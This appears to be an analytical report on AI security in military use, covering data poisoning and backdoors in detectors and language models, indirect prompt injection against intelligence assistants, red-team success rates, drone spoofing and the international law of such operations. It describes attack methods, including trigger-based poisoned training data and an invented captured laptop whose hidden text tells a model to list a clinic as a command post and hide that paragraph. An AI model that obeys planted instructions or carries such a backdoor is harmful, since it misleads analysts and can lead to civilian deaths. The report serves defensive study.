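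Their argument about physical patterns is sensible, but in 2014 the Pentagon found significant cyber vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon it tested, which is a reason not to rely on military cybersecurity. They also pasted the square in digitally during both training and testing instead of trying a printed trigger, and most of the photographs were taken from the ground. A trigger on a roof would have to work despite the same blurring at altitude that made many of Shrestha and colleagues' patterns fail.

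### How little poison a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier work assumed that an adversary needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

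The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

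The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required roughly 155,000 such documents. The same number probably worked at every size because a larger model learns more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poison by more clean text.

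The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. The model still refused when the trigger was absent and scored about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard benchmarks, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

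These results have important limits. The researchers tested simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish and switching from English to German. An adversary might prefer an intelligence assistant that leaves one particular brigade out of its summaries, and nobody knows how many documents that would take. The largest model was small by commercial standards. The researchers also did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later safety training that companies give their products.

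*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), an older paper by Huang and colleagues, found instead that larger models needed a higher share of poisoned data. Poisoning 3% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a 13-billion model needed at least 5% and a 30-billion model at least 10%. The trigger had several parts that all had to be present, which may make it harder to learn. The finding that larger models need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples therefore holds for some simple backdoors but may not apply to all of them.

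The two kinds of model may also differ less than the percentages suggest. Thirty per cent of MilCivVeh is at most 437 images, which is not far from 250 documents. If detectors also responded to the number of poisoned examples rather than the percentage, a few hundred images might be enough to poison a collection of a million. Neither study tested this; the TNO researchers varied the percentage within a single small dataset.

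### Ways in

Public data is the easiest for attackers to reach. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an adversary could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text developers take from Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection, which is far more than 250 documents. Military developers cannot easily avoid public data. According to Liezenga and colleagues, building a military detector without public datasets or models already trained by others is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

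Adversaries could also target the labelling of training data. BadDet only works if the adversary can change labels as well as images, and developers often pay outside firms to do the labelling. An adversary could bribe a worker or place an agent at one of these firms, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Clean-label poisoning methods keep the correct labels and alter the images slightly, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. These methods need less poisoned data to work against image classifiers, and Liezenga and colleagues warn that they would be much more dangerous than BadDet if someone adapted them to detectors.

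A developer can also download a model that already contains a backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists open models and public datasets as the two commonly exploited routes. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Smith and Ingram report that more turned up in 2025. Those files contained ordinary malware that ran when somebody opened them, rather than a learned trigger. But a developer who would load such a file would probably also load a model with a backdoor.

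Attackers can also exploit the software around a model. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI. The usual installation program downloaded the fake instead of the real component, and the fake then copied usernames and files from developers' machines. Someone with that kind of access may be able to change the data or the weights directly. Smith and Ingram argue that this is often more practical for an adversary already inside the network than the mathematical methods in academic papers.

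One route in their survey is especially relevant to drones. Engineers usually compress a model before putting it on a small onboard computer, for example by storing each weight with 8 bits instead of 32. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave only after this compression. An acceptance test on the full-size model would miss such a backdoor, so testers need to examine the compressed version.

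Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, considers the United States particularly vulnerable to data poisoning because its military systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. In Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he nevertheless urges it to poison the training data of rivals such as China and Russia. He thinks the most effective and riskiest route would be through a compromised engineer working for the rival. His article is evidence that military lawyers are discussing such operations, but it documents no actual case. None of the incidents above involved a confirmed backdoor in a military model.

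### Finding and removing the poison

The TNO researchers also built a tool, AutoDetect, that searches a dataset for pasted patterns before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect flags an image if its largest error in any 25-by-25-pixel area is unusually high compared with those in a small set of clean images.

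The researchers scored AutoDetect by the probability that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.94 on MilCivVeh and about 0.97 on two civilian datasets. Several methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than guessing on one of the civilian datasets.

It failed on small patterns, with the score on the same civilian set falling to 0.53 for squares 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for squares 10 pixels wide. It is too early to dismiss small triggers, although Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small squares could affect a detector at all. In their own results, the 10-pixel square had the highest success rate for YOLOv10 with 30% of the images poisoned, at 39%, but wrong labels may explain that figure as well.

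False alarms are a bigger problem in real datasets than in the experiment, where half of the images were poisoned. Suppose a tool catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 images with 100 poisoned, it flags 95 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Even so, people would have to check only about 5,000 images instead of 100,000. The five poisoned images the tool misses may be too few to matter, because 100 documents were not enough to plant a backdoor in any of Souly and colleagues' models.

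For downloaded models, Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures and checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. These show that the file is the one the supplier released, but they offer no protection if the supplier unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. The survey also advises developers to scan models for backdoors and test them on isolated computers first, but testing will not reveal a trigger that the testers do not know.

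More training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the models that switched to German, the trigger gradually became less reliable. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A deployer could not be sure when, or whether, the backdoor had gone.

Defenders have an advantage because the adversary has to commit to a trigger before training, while the deployer can inspect the data later with better tools. This only helps a deployer who has the data. A force that buys a finished commercial model usually does not have the data, and depends on what its contract obliges the supplier to disclose.

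### Tampering in peacetime

An adversary might poison a dataset in peacetime, when IHL generally does not apply, years before a model trained on it is used in a war. Whether poisoning in wartime counts as an attack is a separate question. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that harm during a later war does not bring the earlier tampering under IHL. Lubin (2025) argues more broadly, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, that international law has rules for starting wars and for fighting them but neglects the peacetime preparations that shape both.

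Peacetime tampering instead falls under the general rules on how states treat each other, the most serious of which is the ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Many states judge whether a cyber operation breaches this ban by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional weapons. Corrupting a dataset causes no physical damage or injury at the time. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, therefore conclude in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that poisoning a rival's AI data is unlikely to be a use of force. By contrast, lawyers generally regard Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a use of force, although Corn and Jensen point out that no state has officially called it one.

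It is less clear whether poisoning a model is a use of force if the model later kills people. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army, explains that a state can violate the ban on the use of force through effects it did not intend. Deaths caused by a backdoor might therefore turn the operation into a use of force when they occur. But the deployer's own troops chose to activate the weapon, and there is no settled practice on whether their decision breaks the link between the adversary and the deaths.

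The closest worked example is *Scenario 03* from the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia. In it, a state's intelligence service secretly alters computers before they are delivered to a foreign power company, and later uses them to cut off electricity for days. According to the analysis, it is doubtful that even this is a use of force, because it causes no injuries or physical damage. The case for treating a dormant backdoor as a use of force is weaker, since it has caused less harm than the power cut.

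Poisoning another state's training data can also break the rule against intervention, which forbids coercing a state over matters it has the right to decide for itself. How a country defends itself is almost certainly one of those matters. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of cyber law, reports that most of its experts defined coercion as forcing a state to act, or refrain from acting, against its will. Secret poisoning does not fit this definition easily, because a government can hardly give in to pressure it does not know about.

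Other experts, and the Australian government, say that taking away a state's control over such a matter is enough. Haataja applies similar reasoning to Stuxnet and concludes that it was an unlawful intervention even if Iran was unaware of it. A backdoor meant to disable a country's air defences would probably be an unlawful intervention too. Corn and Jensen focus on an operation's purpose, and believe that a state could design some operations to slow a rival's AI research without breaking the rule. If the poisoned data spreads and a third country trains its model on it, that country has not suffered an intervention, because nobody meant to coerce it.

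States disagree most widely about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) recognises sovereignty as a general principle but not as a separate rule that a cyber operation could break. A 2017 Pentagon memorandum took the same view, which the United States has since abandoned. At the other extreme, the African Union (2024) holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful, even if it does no harm. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty* collects other national positions, several of which fall in between.

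The last column of this table applies each position to a dormant backdoor that a foreign state plants by breaking into a military server. The official statements do not discuss that case.

| Position | What violates sovereignty | A dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2021) | No separate rule for cyber operations | No violation |
| Canada (2022) | Significant harmful effects, including on national defence | Probably no violation until it causes harm |
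| Germany (2021) | Physical harm, or some serious losses of function | Probably no violation while dormant |
| France (2019) | Any cyberattack on French systems, or any effect on French territory by digital means | Violation |
| African Union (2024) | Any unauthorised access | Violation |

Poisoning public data may be the easiest method for an adversary and the hardest to challenge in law. If a foreign agency uploads poisoned pictures to a public website and the deployer downloads them, nobody has broken into the deployer's systems. The African Union's test of unauthorised access does not clearly cover this. France's test might, because it includes effects on French territory, but those effects may not appear until the model receives an input containing the trigger.

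International law does not prohibit peacetime spying as such, although a spy's methods may be unlawful, as CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* explains. An intruder who can alter a training set can usually copy it too, and neither act has a visible effect at first. Changing the data goes beyond spying, but a deployer that discovers the intrusion needs a clean copy of the dataset to prove that anyone changed it. Canada says that cyber espionage does not violate sovereignty, but *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) interprets the African Union's position as the opposite. On that reading, even copying the data would be unlawful in the view of the Union's 55 member states.

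These disagreements affect how a victim may respond. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful. A state may take them only against a state that has broken international law, and only to make it comply. A government that follows the French view could take them as soon as it found the backdoor and identified the culprit. One that follows the British view would first have to show coercion or force. Without that, it could still expel diplomats or impose lawful sanctions. Identifying the culprit may be the greater obstacle, since a poisoned picture on a public website carries little evidence of who made it.

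White looks for a limit in the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that keeps people under the protection of basic humanitarian principles in cases treaties do not cover. He admits that the clause is usually interpreted as applying only in armed conflict, so his proposal is better read as an argument for developing the law than as a description of it. Conti suggests that the United States should voluntarily follow the principles of the law of war by poisoning only military systems and choosing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. That might be possible with a single classified dataset, but a state that poisons a public one cannot control who downloads it, and the users could include hospitals.

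## Language models in command and intelligence systems

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read. Unlike data poisoning, this requires no access to the model's training data. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when someone other than the user has put the instructions in a document, message or web page.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

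Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a captured document. The software joins together the developer's standing instructions $s$, the analyst's request $u$ and the document $d$. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, drawing each new token $y_t$ from the distribution

$$P(y_t\mid s,\,u,\,d,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

The model processes everything to the right of the bar in the same way, and nothing in the calculation gives the enemy's document less authority than the analyst's request. Developers put markers around the document and train the model to follow $s$ and $u$ when $d$ contradicts them. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns their meaning from examples, so it may follow $d$ instead when the document differs from those examples.

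In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw. Websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

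Injection differs from ordinary disinformation because an injected instruction changes how the model handles the other material it reads. The model might drop a genuine report from its summary, or describe a claim as confirmed when nothing supports it. Ordinary disinformation, such as a forged order that gives a false location for a brigade, can fool a person as easily as a model, and intelligence staff have long compared reports to catch such forgeries.

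### From a captured laptop to a target list

In this invented example, the deployer's staff use an assistant that searches captured files, summarises them and drafts entries for a target list. Retreating troops leave a laptop in an abandoned headquarters. It holds a plausible fuel schedule with an extra paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph gives a clinic's coordinates as the location of a brigade command post and cites two intercepted messages as confirmation. It also includes an instruction to leave the paragraph out of any summary.

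| Step | What happens | What could stop it | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Technicians copy the files onto the intelligence network. | Software compares the text visible on the page with the text in the file. | The adversary can put the instruction in plain view, deep in a long document. |
| Screening | A filter scans the text for planted instructions. | The filter holds the file back. | There are endless ways to reword an instruction. |
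| Reading | An analyst asks where the enemy's headquarters are, and the model reads the schedule along with other files. | Training leads the model to ignore the paragraph. | Training does not work every time. |
| Drafting | The model drafts an entry for a command post and cites two intercepts. | Ordinary software blocks the entry, or checks that the intercepts exist and mention the place. | The deployer may have skipped these checks to save time. |
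| Analyst's review | The analyst reads the entry. | The analyst opens the schedule and the intercepts. | The entry looks complete and gives no sign of trouble. |
| Target check | Staff compare the coordinates with protected sites and recent imagery. | The clinic is on the list of protected sites. | The list may be out of date. |
| Approval | A commander decides whether to strike. | The commander asks to see the evidence. | Several people appear to have checked it already. |

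The software check at the drafting step is the most dependable because it works even if nobody recognises the trick. David C recommends fixed limits of this kind and passes on a rule for setting them: a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The enemy officer who wrote the fuel schedule has no right to edit the deployer's target list, so a model that has read the schedule should not have that right either.

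In 2025 researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich published a design that uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request alone, while the other reads the untrusted text and cannot use any tools. This protects the system's actions better than its content, because the second model can still write a misleading summary, and people in intelligence work act on summaries.

### Measured success rates

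*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The competition tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email, a code editor or a web browser. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant was checking for urgent email, and a planted message made it mark a contract deadline as read and leave the deadline out of its summary. An attacker could use the same technique to hide a warning from an intelligence analyst.

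The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action would count as a success. An enemy who booby-trapped a laptop would have neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. They also found strategies that worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several model families. An adversary could therefore develop an injection on a public model and hope that it works on a military one.

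Those models date from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives newer results from Gray Swan. With 15 tries, an injection succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The rate for the best rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2%, and the rates for most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic also reports harder tests, some using automated red teams that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

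| Setting | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 with filters | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier red team | 9.3% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Coding, stronger red team | 56.9% | 12.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Web browsing | 2.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |

The filters inspect incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, a second filter also blocked dangerous actions, so an injection had to get past both. The test with the stronger coding red team favored the attacker more than real conditions do, according to Anthropic. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, that red team got past Fable 5.1 and its filters at least once in 36 of them.

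An attack success rate of zero may only mean that the red team was not good enough. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test in February 2026. By September the stronger red team succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against Opus 5, a newer model. The zero rates for browsing deserve similar caution, because the testers developed those injections against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused them.

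Models have become more resistant to attack, though. In the February tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an adversary allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. In the equivalent test of Fable 5.1, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, although the scenarios may have changed between the two tests.

OpenAI has built an automated red team, GPT-Red, which found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used what it learned to train later models. One type of injection comes directly from the user and imitates the model's own reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its success rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6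 is weaker against instructions that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how material from the captured laptop would reach it.

A system can also be easier to attack than its best model. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests about cybersecurity from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test without injection filters, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An armed force that buys models from several suppliers and routes work between them needs to test every model that might read enemy text.

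Low rates are less reassuring when an adversary can try many times. On Gray Swan's benchmark, five of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1 succeeded, a rate of about 0.07%. If each planted document had that chance independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would work is

$$1-(1-0.0007)^{1000}\approx 50\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a trick once will probably resist it again, and repeated failures may alert the defender. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an email assistant built on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets. Willison agrees that the newer models are much harder to manipulate, but still advises against using them where an injection could cause irreversible damage, which in military use would include an air strike.

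### Models on classified networks

These figures all come from commercial products and may not apply to the versions armed forces use. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies' technology will help staff combine data, understand the situation and make decisions. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which hold information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

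The announcement does not specify what the models may do without approval or how the department filters their inputs. In July, Senator Warren's office criticised the department in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) for failing to tell Congress and the public how it uses these tools.

A classified network keeps outsiders from logging in and makes it hard for a manipulated model to send secrets to the enemy. But staff bring captured files and intercepts onto the network to study them, so text written by the enemy can still reach the model. A manipulated model is therefore more likely to produce a corrupted assessment than to leak secrets.

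*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial models give adversaries more ways into military systems, partly because anyone can study the public models that the military versions are based on. It concludes that armed forces may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models. Injections written for one model can work on another, which supports this concern. But a purpose-built military model could still treat data as instructions, and it would probably get far less testing than a product that thousands of people try to break.

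### The Army's own agents

Users of the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, numbered 1.3 million in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In August 2026 Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber systems, asked companies to help ensure that agents do not add to the Army's vulnerabilities. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

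Sok was speaking about Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders faster than human analysts can. An intruder controls some of that data and could, for example, hide an instruction in the name of a file or account. The Army wants a full record of every action, an "undo" function, and a master switch that stops the more serious pending actions within seconds. These features limit the damage from a manipulated agent but don't prevent the manipulation. An undo function is also much more useful after an agent blocks an account than after it fires a weapon.

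Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that humans check the agents' work and that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He also described gradually reducing the guardrails. That approach makes sense for ordinary mistakes, which become rarer as the agents improve. Months of good behaviour are weaker evidence that the agents can resist prompt injection, because adversaries may not have tried to manipulate them yet.

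### The memo on the Army's command system

An internal Army memo warned in September 2025 of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" in an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), as Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed the memo on 5 September. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a defence technology company, had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

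The memo called the prototype "very high risk", according to Stone, a Reuters reporter. Any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not record what users did, and several applications from outside suppliers had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

Particle News' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* summarises the replies. Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version and that it had dealt with the problems. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. All these statements come from parties responsible for the system, and no independent test of the repairs is public. The Army has since expanded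 NGC2, and in June 2026 it chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the system's shared data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The problems in the memo were mostly failures of access control, which limits who can see or change data. An intruder exploits such a failure by using an account or a software flaw to reach data that should be off limits. A prompt injection can work even when everyone has the right permissions. The analyst is allowed to open the captured file and the assistant is allowed to read it, but the harm comes from what the assistant does next. Stricter passwords and permissions would not have stopped the fuel schedule from reaching the model.

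Poor access control still makes an injection more dangerous, because an assistant that works with its user's permissions can access whatever the user can. In the early prototype, users could access everything. Missing activity records would also make it harder for investigators to tell an injection from an honest mistake.

### No publicly confirmed case

No adversary is publicly confirmed to have manipulated a military language model. Neither the NGC2 memo nor the public accounts of Maven's wartime use describe such a case. But researchers have repeatedly demonstrated indirect injections against commercial products, so the method is well established.

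The lack of a confirmed military case is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because armed forces would have good reasons to keep one secret and might not detect it. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, judges also assessed the agent's final answer, and an injection counted as a success only if that answer gave no sign of the injection.

### Human approval as a safeguard

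Defenders of military AI often reply that a person makes the final decision. They have a good argument, since a trick that works on a model usually does not work on a person who sees the original. Anyone who found the hidden paragraph in the fuel schedule would realise at once that something was wrong, and anyone who checked recent imagery might see ambulances outside the "command post".

But reviewers often see only the model's account. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agents record their actions, but that the records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively. In the example, an officer who reads only the draft entry is reading the assistant's paraphrase of the adversary's text.

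Speed makes this worse. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes the Army's overall aim for AI in command and control as "human decisions at machine speed". Sankar's account of planning with Maven works out to about 14 seconds per strike, too little time to open a captured document, let alone compare it with two intercepts.

People also tend to trust automated advice even when they have evidence against it. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had student volunteers carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert its users to an event, they missed it more often than volunteers working without the aid. Some also followed its wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it. Trained officers might do better than students, but training has not always prevented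 such mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's trained crew had about a minute to decide.

Khlaaf and colleagues point to Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, as a precedent for error-prone targeting. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed that account. Lavender and the Patriot both required people to check a machine's output under pressure, although neither is a language model and neither case involved known manipulation.

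Adding reviewers helps only if they check the evidence independently. Suppose an analyst and a commander would each miss a planted entry 30% of the time. If the commander checks the sources independently, the entry gets past both of them 9% of the time, but if the commander trusts the analyst's judgment, it still gets past both 30% of the time.

Proper checking may take less time than its critics fear. Checking each of 1,000 targets against the original sources for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 people. That is a small part of the time that Sankar says Maven saves, so a force could check every target and still save most of that time.

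The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a June 2026 presidential memorandum says that commanders remain accountable for the use of AI, which gives them a reason to insist on such checks. But if a planted instruction makes the model leave out a report that families are sheltering in a building, commanders may see nothing on the screen to question, just as when a pattern hides a launcher from a detector.

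## Who is the attacker when a missile is hacked in flight

An adversary who cannot deceive the people and software that choose targets may still be able to divert the weapon after launch. The best-known claim of this kind concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth spy drone. Iran captured one in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer soon said that Iran had hijacked it.

### The RQ-170

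The engineer told the Christian Science Monitor anonymously that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communication links and then changed its GPS coordinates, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. Fox News adds that they had supposedly learned how to do this from drones that came down earlier.

Engineers call this method spoofing. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves cover about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny change in timing shifts the result a long way. A spoofer transmits imitation signals that are stronger than the real ones and gradually alters their timing. If the drone's true position is $x$ and the false signals add an error $d$, the autopilot calculates its position as $x+d$. It steers until that figure matches its destination $g$, so the drone really arrives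 at

$$x=g-d$$

A spoofer who knows the destination can therefore choose where the drone ends up without breaking into its computer. An error that grows by 10 metres per second reaches 36 kilometres in an hour.

In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used this method to divert a small civilian helicopter drone in a test in New Mexico. A military aircraft is a harder target because its receiver can use encrypted signals that an outsider cannot easily imitate, and its motion sensors give a second estimate of its position.

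Nobody disputes that Iran got the drone, but how it did so remains unconfirmed. A senior American official called the engineer's account "ludicrous", and Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reports that the US military blamed a malfunction. The law professor Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). Owano's *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (2011) reports that GPS specialists thought the technique possible but were not sure Iran had used it. None of these accounts mentions AI.

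### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

Both sides in Ukraine routinely jam and spoof drones. In late 2024 Ukraine's air force repeatedly reported that Russian attack drones had flown into Belarus, and press reports attributed this to Ukrainian spoofing. Companies also sell equipment that takes over small commercial drones by imitating their controllers.

The clearest case of damage in a third state came on 7 May 2026, when two Ukrainian drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and hit a fuel depot 40 kilometres inside the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, according to Höller (2026) in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Ukraine had sent the drones and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them from targets in Russia. Höller calls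 this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia uses the tactic. But Sybiha had an obvious reason to blame Russia, because his country's drones had hit a friendly state. Jamming can also make a drone lose track of its position and wander without anyone choosing where it goes.

The incidents have continued. CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot* reports that in June Latvia shot down a drone whose arrival it attributed to Russian electronic warfare, and that another landed in Moldova. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia on the night before 11 November. Again, there is no public evidence that anyone manipulated an AI model. The drones may have carried some AI, but false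 navigation signals would divert them with or without it.

No state is publicly known to have hacked a missile in flight and steered it to a new target. The World Economic Forum's *Why cyberattacks on missile systems are such a dangerous game* (2019) describes American cyber operations against Iranian and North Korean missiles, but these were meant to stop launches or interfere with the supply chain.

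More autonomy could make a takeover harder to notice. Vignard points out that operators cannot easily tell whether a weapon that is out of contact is still working properly, and that an adversary has longer to find a flaw in a weapon that stays out for a long time. Operators used to AI behaving in surprising ways may also miss a sign of tampering.

### What counts as an attack

CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, by the lawyers Tsvetelina van Benthem and Henning Lahmann, works through four invented incidents in a war between State A, which has advanced networked missiles, and State B, which has skilled hackers. Van Benthem and Lahmann accept that hacking a missile in flight may seem a marginal concern today, but they expect it to matter more as autonomous weapons give both sides more time to change a weapon's course.

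The first question in each incident is who carried out an attack, which Article 49 of AP I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A cyber operation can qualify because of its effects, so hacking a missile to change its course can be as much an attack as launching it.

CCDCOE concludes that a person who changes a missile's course, knowing that this will cause violent effects, is carrying out an attack even if they want to save lives. Otherwise a commander could escape the rules by claiming a good motive. CCDCOE cites Chile Eboe-Osuji, a judge at the International Criminal Court, who wrote in 2021 that "purpose or motive does not define a conduct as an 'attack'".

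In Article 49 "the adversary" means the opponent of whoever commits the violence. When B takes over A's missile, B's adversary is A.

### A state redirects its own missile

State A launches a missile at a building it believes is a military objective. While the missile is in the air, State A learns that the building is a home with people inside and steers the missile into an empty parking lot nearby. Air forces call this tactic "shift cold".

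The launch was an attack, but lawyers disagree about how to classify the turn. Michael Schmitt and Matthew King argue that it can be part of the original attack, since the aircraft, the weapon and the people controlling it are the same. But this view would also cover an operator who turned the missile towards a more crowded street. Adil Haque treats the turn as cancelling the attack, provided the operator acts solely to spare civilians. CCDCOE objects that this brings motive back into the definition. In its view, the turn cancels one attack and begins another, because A knowingly chose a new place for the missile to strike.

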